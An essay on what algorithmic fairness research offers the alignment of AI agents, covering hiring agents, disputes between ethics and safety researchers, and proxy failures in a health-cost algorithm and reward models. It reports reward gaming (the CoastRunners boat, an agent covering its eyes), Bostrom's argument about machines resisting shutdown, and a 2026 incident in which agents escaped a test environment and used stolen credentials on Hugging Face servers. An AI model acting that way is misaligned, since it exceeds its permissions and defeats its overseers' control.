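# What algorithmic fairness research offers the alignment of AI agents

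## Fairness research, alignment research and AI agents

Fairness research studies how algorithms treat people unequally and how to hold the algorithms' makers to account. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Fairness research took shape from about 2014 around programs that score people, such as borrowers and defendants. Alignment research grew up around programs that learn to pursue a goal, and now deals largely with AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on somebody's behalf. Many writers place fairness under "AI ethics" and alignment under "AI safety". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the ethics side as focused on the immediate social effects of systems already in use, and the safety side as focused on technical guarantees and long-term risk. Agents have begun to do work,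 such as hiring, that fairness researchers spent a decade examining in simpler systems. It is an open question how much of what those researchers built still works on agents.

### Systems that score people

Before large language models (text-producing models such as those behind ChatGPT), fairness researchers mostly studied scoring systems. Bail is the standard example. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial, and some courts supply a prediction of whether the defendant will commit a crime or miss a court date. The prediction is based on criminal history, demographic data and sometimes an interview. Lenders similarly use employment and credit history to predict repayment. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a catalogue of the field's definitions, also lists hiring, welfare eligibility, child-protection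 screening and immigration detention.

In all these cases, an algorithm uses a fixed set of facts about a person to make one prediction. The population is known because everyone in it has gone through the same step, either an arrest or a loan application. Researchers also tend to reduce the decision to two options, release or detain, grant or deny, though a real judge can set bail or order supervision.

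This simplicity made measurement possible, because anyone with a record of each person and the decision they received could count how often the system turned down members of each group. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that this counting relies on several simplifications. It treats each decision separately, although refusing a loan to one member of a family may stop another from repaying theirs. It gives everyone's loss the same weight, so a refused loan for schooling counts no more than a refused loan for a holiday home. It leaves out time, although people may change their behaviour in response to the system's decisions. The records are also incomplete, since nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have turned up in court. Fairness researchers therefore knew that their measures fitted even scoring systems only roughly, so the problem did not begin with agents.

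Another weakness is what the model predicts. Courts care about crime, but their data record arrests, so the model predicts re-arrest as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the proxy makes that group look more criminal than it is, and even a model that predicts re-arrest perfectly will repeat the error.

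Two of the field's terms come from American employment law. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex, as when an employer throws out applications from women. Disparate impact means that a rule or system appears neutral but produces worse outcomes for one group, as when a minimum height requirement shuts out more women than men. According to the National Law Review, disparate treatment is intentional, whereas data on outcomes can establish disparate impact without proof of intent. The employer still has a defence if the practice is job-related and the business needs it.

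Disparate impact is under legal challenge in the United States. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared that the federal agency enforcing employment discrimination law had been interpreting the concept unconstitutionally. Employers' liability does not depend on that agency's guidelines, so repealing them would not end it, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) warned. Disparate impact is useful for measuring how a system affects people, whatever the courts decide about it.

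Fairness researchers also studied how people should be able to examine a running system and challenge its decisions. An audit is a structured examination of a system or its maker against a stated standard, by insiders or outsiders. Contestability means that people affected by a decision can learn of it, challenge it and have it changed. For example, a person refused a loan can contest the refusal if the bank gives its reasons, corrects any wrong entry in the credit file and decides again.

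### Objectives, rewards and misalignment

Alignment researchers start from a different worry, that a machine will be good at the wrong thing. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) traces this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure it is the purpose they want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, with the emphasis at present on behaviour. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) documents other ways researchers use the word.

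The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, in return. Training changes the program so that it collects more reward. The objective is whatever the system is set to achieve, which in reinforcement learning usually means the total reward over time. Misalignment is a gap between the system's resulting goals or behaviour and those that people intended or would want.

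Such gaps can be very wide. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe a program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles, crashing into obstacles and picking up points, and never finished the race. The score was a proxy for racing well, much as re-arrest is a proxy for crime. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent that put a bucket over its head because its reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see.

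In an example from the same work, the reward was not obviously at fault. An agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned a second goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. So a designer who has chosen a sensible reward still has to find out what the system learned from it.

Whose intentions count is a separate question. When Gabriel and Ghazavi surveyed technical alignment research in 2021, most researchers studied whether one machine did what one person wanted. Fairness researchers had been asking about the people a system affects, who seldom chose the system or its goal.

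### The hiring agent

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as using tools, sending messages or running code. Where to draw the line is a judgment call. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, requires an agent to be able to use outside software at least three times without step-by-step instructions, and to change things on a computer as well as read them. Nearly all of the 30 products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which are general-purpose, meaning they are not built for a single task.

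Suppose a manager at a firm asks such an assistant to fill a vacancy for a payroll accountant and book interviews within two weeks. The assistant turns the request into a list of requirements. It searches a professional network, databases and the open web, drops people who don't seem to fit, and writes to the rest. It answers their questions about pay and hours, ranks those who are interested, and books interviews with the top five, the only candidates whose names the manager sees.

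Similar products are on sale. LinkedIn launched one in October 2024, and the AI Agent Index's *LinkedIn Talent Agents* entry lists its intended tasks as creating job postings and search filters, managing a candidate pipeline, drafting messages and scheduling interviews. The entry lists no safety evaluation by the company and no outside testing. HR Brew (2025) reported that, by LinkedIn's own count, the product had more than 500 companies and 8,000 early users by September 2025.

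Research on AI recruiting agents lags behind the market. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, coded 40 works on AI in recruitment, which they chose to show the range of the field rather than to represent its proportions. In 24 of them, the system made predictions over a fixed collection of people or jobs. Only six dealt with systems that choose their own next step, and only two of those systems could contact a candidate. One of the two is an AI interviewer, which a recruitment provider tested in a field experiment with 70,884 applications. Applicants interviewed by the AI received more offers, started more jobs and stayed on more often in the short term, but human recruiters still evaluated them and chose whom to hire. None of the 40 works establishes that an AI system can safely make the final hiring decision on its own.

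### From one score to a course of action

A scoring system takes one step, but the hiring agent may take dozens, and each limits what the later ones can do. As Zhao and Wei observe, even a perfect ranking cannot include a qualified person whom the search never found. In their fictional example, an employer looking for an engineer would like experience with several languages. Before any ranking starts, the system might treat this preference as a requirement without saying so. It might also assume that a candidate has no right to work because the profile doesn't mention it. Someone who inspected only the final ranking would see neither error. Zhao and Wei conclude that evaluators have to judge the whole trajectory, meaning the intermediate evidence and actions as well as the result.

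The agent also doesn't work from a list. The firm asked for an accountant and left the agent to decide whom to consider. In *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026), a strong web-searching agent answered one request with five people. A second agent, built for the purpose, found 46, and none of the five was among them. This comparison proves little, because it covers a single request and the second agent is the paper's own product. But in the paper's broader benchmark, the second agent found more of the relevant people than any rival, and still found only 24 per cent of those that all the systems found between them. Nobody knows how many more relevant people were on the web, whereas an investigator studying a bail algorithm can at least identify everyone who was under consideration.

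Chance also affects systems built on language models, which often score the same file differently from one run to the next. A conventional scoring formula returns the same score every time. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, used two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to screen made-up résumés in two ways. In one, a single call to the model scored the résumé against the job posting. In the other, a candidate's agent that saw only the résumé exchanged messages with an employer's agent that saw only the posting, until a fixed rule passed or failed the application. Gao and Jiang ran both procedures three times on 191 borderline applications. With the pair of agents, 28 applications passed in one run and failed in another using GPT-5.5, and 21 did so using Opus 4.7. With the single call, only two did so using GPT-5.5 and five using Opus 4.7.

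About half of this seemingly large difference between agents and simpler systems comes from where the threshold was set. The single call passed very few borderline cases. When Gao and Jiang lowered its threshold until it passed about as many as the agents did, its decisions varied on 15 and 14. Some of the instability therefore comes from language models themselves, however they are used.

The experiment also gives a first idea of what happens when an employer's agent meets a candidate's agent. With matched thresholds and GPT-5.5 as the model, 43 applications passed every run of the single call and 36 passed every run of the two-agent exchange, but only 24 did both. With Opus 4.7, the counts were 28 and 20, with 12 in common. No threshold on the single call's scores could reproduce the two-agent selection. The dialogue may not be the cause, because the two procedures also used different decision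 rules and the agents had a preliminary skills filter. Gao and Jiang did no demographic analysis either, so it is unknown whether the change in selection would help or hurt any group.

Tools matter because a score has no effect until somebody acts on it, and tools let the agent act. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often do harm only when a user follows their output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. The hiring agent might merge two people with the same name into one profile, rely on a web page that is three years out of date, or send a candidate a message that the manager hasn't approved and that can't be taken back once it has been read.

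Finally, most of the people whom the hiring agent affects never used it. This was also true of earlier systems, since defendants did not ask for a risk score. But defendants know they have a case, and refused borrowers know they applied. An accountant whose profile the agent opened and dropped in the first minute does not know that the agent considered them. Even people who do hear from the agent may not realise that it is an AI, since most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed do not tell outsiders this by default.

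These differences affect each tool of fairness research differently, because each tool requires different things of the system. Comparing the outcomes of two groups requires a list of the people considered and a decision for each. A paired test changes one feature of a case, such as the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. It requires a system that gives steady answers, or at least a tester who knows how often the answers change when the case stays the same. An auditor needs a standard and a system that stays the same long enough to examine. To contest a decision, a person has to know about it, and somebody has to be able to find the step at which it was made. Scoring systems roughly met most of these conditions. What fairness research can offer alignment depends on whether agents also meet them, or whether the people who build and use agents could make them do so.

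## How the two communities came into dispute

Fairness research can help with agents only if alignment researchers are willing to borrow from it, and the two communities have been on poor terms for years. They began separately and fell out before a wide audience in 2023. The quarrel was partly about research, but much of it concerned the companies that build AI, which also employ many of AI's critics.

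### Separate beginnings

In December 2014, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning, at a machine-learning conference in Montreal. More workshops followed, and in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica gave the field its best-known case by investigating COMPAS, a program that scored American defendants. Two annual conferences began in 2018, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (now known as FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes these as the two main venues for what people usually call AI ethics.

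The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought alignment to general readers in the same year as the first workshop. Bostrom argued that people might build a machine far more capable than themselves, and that its goals need not resemble theirs. Almost any goal would give such a machine a reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off.

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues illustrated this worry with a cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or turn off its vision so that it sees no mess. They sorted such accidents into five research problems: harmful side effects, gaming of the reward, supervision that is impractical to give often, dangerous experimentation, and mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings. They also listed fairness among the related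 subjects that other people were studying, and expected work in each field to be useful to the others.

That same month, the researcher Kate Crawford took a less friendly view in the New York Times. She wrote that worry about superintelligent machines distracted people from the discrimination that existing systems already produced, a charge that is therefore almost as old as the two fields.

The two communities also published in different places. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone and note that safety researchers often release new work as preprints and blog posts. A fairness researcher who kept up with the conferences could easily miss this work.

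### Two early appeals for peace

By the end of the decade, people commonly told the two groups apart by timescale. One group worried about near-term matters such as bias and privacy, the other about long-term ones such as machines beyond human control. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (January 2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called this split a mistake. Decisions about today's systems affect what people can do about later ones, so each side had reason to take an interest in the other's work.

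In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate questions: how advanced the systems under study are, how far into the future their effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Research can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another, such as a study of how a hiring program now in use will shape careers over thirty years.

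This useful clarification would settle a dispute that was only about timing. But large companies employed many of the researchers who were supposed to find fault with their products, and that arrangement broke down at Google at the end of 2020.

### Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, was known for a 2018 study that found facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35 per cent of the time and made almost no mistakes on white men. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on large language models. They warned about the energy the models consume, the prejudices they absorb from web text, and readers' tendency to find meaning in fluent sentences that a program has assembled from statistical patterns. Google was building such models for its own products, and it asked her to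 withdraw the paper (Fortune, 2020).

Gebru and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, each described what happened next in an email, Gebru to a group of colleagues and Dean to staff. Both emails are in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing it, and had sent it to more than thirty researchers for comment. Two months later, her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper within about a week. The objections were in a confidential document that her manager could read to her, but nobody would tell her who had written it. She sent a detailed response and received the same order.

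According to Dean, Google required two weeks to review a paper, but this one arrived a day before the conference deadline and was submitted before the reviewers had replied. The reviewers then found that it fell short of Google's standard because it ignored relevant research, such as work on making large models more efficient and reducing their bias. Gebru responded with a list of conditions, including that Google give her the names of everyone consulted and their exact feedback. If Google refused, she would leave and work on an end date. Dean wrote that Google accepted her resignation.

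Gebru said that Dean had fired her for the email to her colleagues and that Google had cut off her account. According to NDTV, a manager wrote in the message ending her employment that Google could not meet her demands and respected her decision to leave, but also that parts of her email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Both accounts of the timetable could be true, since telling the policy staff about a planned paper is different from submitting it for review. The claim that Gebru resigned is harder to accept, because even on Dean's account she had proposed to settle a leaving date, and Google did not wait for one. Dean's scientific objections are also ones that referees routinely raise. They would justify asking for revisions, as Dean acknowledged Google's reviewers often did, but they explain an order to withdraw the paper less well. FAccT published the paper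 in March 2021.

By then Google had also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru and is listed on the paper under a pseudonym. Google said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security rules, in part by removing confidential documents.

### The pause letter

The dispute became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. In this open letter, the institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should force them to stop if they refused. It proposed that during the pause the laboratories and independent experts write shared safety rules, with outside experts checking compliance. It also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for technical safety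 research. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. CSER, a Cambridge research centre, lists Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had called for peace between the two communities in 2019, among the signatories in its *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

The letter's notes list the Stochastic Parrots paper first. The institute cited it, along with other works, for the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. According to ForkLog, Gebru replied online that her paper had treated claims of human-competitive intelligence as one of the biggest harms of language models. She had a point, because the risks the paper documents are those of systems that she and her coauthors thought understood nothing.

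Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered in full on 31 March, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They accused the institute of fearmongering and hype about imaginary digital minds. They also accused it of following a dangerous ideology, longtermism, which is roughly the view that people today should give great moral weight to the far future. They said the institute envisioned enhanced posthumans who colonise space and create trillions of digital people.

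Gebru and colleagues also wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and named the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was partly unfair. The institute had asked for watermarks on synthetic media and objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders", and they themselves cited both points with approval. But they were right about workers and data, because the letter doesn't mention how companies obtain their training data or treat the people who filter their models' output.

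These charges rested on a disagreement about responsibility. Gebru and colleagues held that people who speak of powerful digital minds blame the product and let its builders escape responsibility. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They didn't want academics to make the decisions about AI either, since many depend on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted a say for the people affected, including migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers.

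Mitchell made the point about money more bluntly. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes her as saying that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and identifies Elon Musk's foundation as a major donor. She also complained that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant.

The Future of Life Institute published its own answers on the same day, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It replied to the charge of hype by saying that existing systems already matched people at a wide variety of tasks and that it knew of no natural barrier to further progress, though it acknowledged that it might be wrong. It said that it was also concerned about present harms such as discrimination and the concentration of economic power, and cited its support for the European Union's AI Act. It suggested measuring how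 powerful a model is by the amount of computing used to train it.

It made no accusation in return, but other people did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh record the usual accusations, which are that AI ethics researchers deny what AI can do and work on "non-technical" problems with no bearing on humanity's long-term future. The same study notes that some critics of AI safety accuse the field's founders of bad motives.

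In their documents, both sides called for tighter regulation and for companies to be legally liable for the harm their systems cause, so they could have campaigned together for these measures. They disagreed about which harms deserved the effort and whether the institute was a suitable ally.

### From the extinction statement to a joint association

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The laboratories had faced a demand in March, but the statement their leaders signed in May required nothing in particular of them, which probably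 did little to reassure people who distrusted the companies. In the release the center also called it crucial to address harms that people were already suffering. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, gave malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as examples of immediate risks, but left out discrimination.

The suspicion that talk of extinction suits the companies can be correct even if the danger is real, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas observed in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024). They argued that the picture of two hostile camps was largely false, and found a good deal of goodwill between the communities and a wider range of opinion than two labels could describe. They suggested, among other things, that people say so publicly when they agree with the other side.

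Also in 2024, some alignment researchers began to complain about their employers in terms Gebru might have used. In June, current and former staff of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (reprinted by VentureBeat), asking for protection for employees who raised concerns about risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied by pointing to its anonymous hotline and the Safety and Security Committee it had set up about a week before.

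The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name combines the two communities' terms, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its founders included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on the pause letter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see the association as a sign of efforts to bring the communities together.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

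In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Mitchell was working at Hugging Face when she signed the 2023 reply about imaginary digital minds. After the incident, the loss of control over AI systems was no longer a purely hypothetical risk, although the incident doesn't show that the agents have minds. The complaint that companies should answer for their products also applies to it.

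OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

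OpenAI said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that their dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not specify them (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

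Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October to the company's oversight bodies, including the committee that OpenAI had presented as a safeguard in 2024. They wrote that the company was still making its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies to keep models monitorable, so that people can still check what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. He had cleared this with his managers and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for the access to be removed, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the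 executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking a story to the press about the monitorability of OpenAI's latest model. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

People outside OpenAI can't reconcile these accounts because they don't have the messages that would settle the matter. An employee may act in good faith and still break a rule, and a company may enforce a real rule selectively.

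On the day the letter appeared, Bengio (2026) published an appeal to researchers at the leading companies in the newsletter Transformer, under a headline that told those who prioritise safety to leave. He had signed both of the 2023 statements. He granted that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thought their safety work was failing to slow a dangerous race, in part because it conflicted with the companies' main goal of shipping the next model. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that wants to recruit such people, so he has an interest in their leaving. The three people OpenAI had just dismissed instead advised their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission.

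Benton (2026) had also blamed commercial pressure, a month before Bengio did. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* announced Benton's move to METR and argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. In 2023 Gebru and colleagues had described the race to build larger models as a series of decisions driven by profit. Some alignment researchers now largely agree with them about the cause, though they still fear different consequences.

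### The two departures compared

Both Google and OpenAI removed people whose work was to find fault with their technology, and both cited the employees' conduct. The employees at both companies say they never saw the full case against them. Google wouldn't tell Gebru who had criticised her paper. Korbak and colleagues had heard rumours of an allegation about a board-level memo, but OpenAI never put the allegation to them. Fairness researchers would call this a failure of contestability, because the company wrote the rules, investigated the breach and gave the verdict. Most of the evidence comes from the people who lost their jobs, but Dean confirmed in an email that Gebru had to demand her reviewers' names and exact comments.

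The Google case is much stronger evidence than the OpenAI case that companies suppress criticism. Both sides agree that Google's managers stopped a particular paper about a technology the company was developing. METR's report had been public for a month, and Korbak and colleagues don't identify any finding that OpenAI blocked. They also write of OpenAI with pride, whereas Gebru had openly criticised Google, including over its treatment of women and Black employees. OpenAI also had a better claim to secrecy, because its staff were handling details of a break-in. The reasons OpenAI gave most resemble those Google gave for dismissing Mitchell.

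Outsiders can also read the Stochastic Parrots paper and judge whether Dean's objections justified withdrawing it. Gebru could continue her research elsewhere because she worked largely from published studies. Korbak and Balesni studied unreleased models and an incident inside the company, so when they lost their jobs, they also lost access to what they studied. That makes dismissal a greater threat to alignment researchers than it was to Gebru, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

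The proposed remedies also differ. In 2020, Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing internal documents and seek outside pressure, and by 2023 she wanted the people affected by AI systems to have a say. Korbak and colleagues appealed to OpenAI's own committees and asked for expert auditors to have more access.

Two famous cases are a poor guide to how critics inside companies usually fare, because employees who win an argument internally, or decide not to start one, seldom make the news. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and they don't report that the company punished anyone for it.

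## The case that fairness and alignment are one problem

Much of the quarrel between the two communities was about companies and priorities, so it doesn't settle whether they study the same thing. Some writers think they do, because in their view a biased scoring program and a misbehaving agent fail in the same way. People want one thing, they set the machine to pursue something measurable that usually goes along with it, and somebody suffers when the two differ.

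Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) brought this idea to general readers. It covers both racially skewed risk scores and game-playing programs that exploit their rewards. The book describes the problem as how to make models "capture our norms and values", understand what people mean and do what they want, which applies to bail algorithms as well as robots.

Gabriel and Ghazavi reached a similar position through philosophy. They describe biased systems in courts, hospitals and lending as cases of "social value misalignment", in which a technology doesn't do what society wants. On this view, an unfair system is misaligned with the public, or part of it, even if it does what its owner wants.

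### A health algorithm that predicted cost

One of the cases Gabriel and Ghazavi cite is unusually good evidence because the investigators could see what the algorithm's makers had designed it to predict. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, this kind of software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest such tools.

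The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and the algorithm's yearly scores. The system automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm didn't use race. It took a patient's insurance claims from one year and predicted the cost of their care in the next.

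The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Black patients with a median score cost $5,147 on average, and white patients with the same score cost $4,995. But when Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic illnesses, they found that Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had 4.8 and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse measures of blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure than white patients with the same score. Among patients with equal numbers of illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so by predicting cost accurately, the algorithm underestimated how sick they were relative to white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference in cost to obstacles such as transport and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system.

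A simulation showed how much this mattered. It replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. These figures show the size of the gap, but a real algorithm can't achieve as much because it has to predict who will be ill.

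A more realistic experiment kept the training method and changed only the label, the quantity the model learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The change made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as the share of all costs accounted for by its highest-risk group fell from 16.5 to 12.1 per cent.

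Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, and changed nothing else in the model. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

### The boat race and the hospital

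The CoastRunners program, which circled for points and never finished the race, failed in much the same way as the hospital's model. Its designers wanted it to race well but had it maximise the game's score. The hospital wanted to help its sickest patients, but the manufacturer had built the model to predict costs. Both proxies were reasonable, since good racers tend to score well and sick people tend to need expensive care. But the boat could collect points for ever without finishing, and some patients who needed care didn't get it, so their costs understated their needs. In both cases the developers were watching the proxy, which still looked good, so they couldn't see the failure there. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds.

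But only the boat program searched for ways to raise its score, and it circled because circling raised it. The health algorithm was a formula that developers fitted to past costs and hospitals then ran. It couldn't run up a patient's bill to make a prediction come true, and it didn't look for patients whose costs misrepresented their health. Those misleading costs were in the records before anyone wrote the software.

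This affects how an investigator can find the fault. Obermeyer and colleagues found theirs by comparing old records of cost and illness. Someone who studied old records of people playing CoastRunners might have concluded that the score was a sound proxy for racing well, and it may have been for people who were trying to win. But a program that searches for points can find ways to score highly without racing well, and a more capable program can find more of them.

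CoastRunners is a toy example from 2016. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026 to get information for a task also pursued their goal in a way nobody wanted. Their case is less similar to the hospital case, because the harm came from the means they used. Alignment researchers might call it a side effect rather than a gamed reward.

The boat's behaviour also disappointed mainly its own designers. The health algorithm harmed patients but partly served its buyers, because one purpose of the programme was to reduce costs. It might therefore have passed a check on whether it did what its buyers intended. This is why Gabriel and Ghazavi need the word "social" in "social value misalignment".

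### Whether a test measures what it names

If both fields suffer from bad proxies, both need a way to find them early. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows one from the social sciences. Social scientists call something that can't be measured directly, such as need for care or skill at teaching, a construct, and they ask whether a measurement of it is reliable and valid. A reliable measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. The paper describes a New York teacher whom a scoring model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

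Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide this into seven questions: whether the results look plausible, whether they cover the whole construct and nothing else, whether they agree with other sound measures of it, whether they avoid tracking some other construct by accident, whether they predict related facts that didn't go into them, whether they support known hypotheses, and what happens when people use them. Cost looks plausible as a measure of need, but it fails on several of the other questions. It made Black patients seem to need less care, although their health was worse on average, and patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy.

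*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* disputes that this method would have caught the fault. It argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a measure of how much care people use. That is true if the developers had written down that they wanted to measure "use". If they had written "need" and compared Black and white patients, cost would have failed the check. So the method depends on people stating their aim honestly and comparing the right groups.

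Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, make stating the aim a separate step. An evaluator starts with a broad idea, such as text that demeans social groups, and narrows it to an explicit definition. The evaluator then builds an instrument, such as instructions for human raters, and uses it to take measurements. People who couldn't judge the instrument can still argue about the definition. Wallach and colleagues also say that evaluators must recheck an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new setting.

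The same questions apply to alignment benchmarks. Developers can't ask people to rate every answer that a language model gives in training, so they often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. The reward model's score is a proxy for human approval, much as cost was a proxy for need. RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, uses pairs of answers in which its makers have marked one as better, and counts how often each reward model scores that answer higher. The test is plausible on its face, but it may not cover everything developers want, because a choice between two finished answers reveals little about how an agent should behave over forty steps.

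The leading reward models may not agree with one another. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared ten of them, including Skywork models that stood third, fifth and tenth on the RewardBench leaderboard. It examined which words or word fragments each model scored highest and lowest as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' rankings of these answers differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. A high place on RewardBench therefore doesn't establish that two models measure the same thing.

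The question has no right answer, and few users want one-word replies, so the disagreement could be harmless in ordinary use. It is more worrying in training, which pushes a language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including strange answers that no benchmark contains. Agreement between the reward models wouldn't show that they were accurate. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS would probably agree with other risk scores based on arrests, because they all have the same fault.

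Other researchers have begun to ask these questions about AI evaluation tools. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies them to language models that judge other models' work, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) to evaluations of agents, in which errors can compound across several automated stages.

### Five errors that fairness researchers found in their own work

Even a valid test of a model can miss what happens once people use it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticised their own field for treating fairness as a property of software rather than of the courts and workplaces that use it. They described five forms of this error, which they called traps. They weren't writing about alignment, so whether alignment researchers make the same errors is a matter of judgement.

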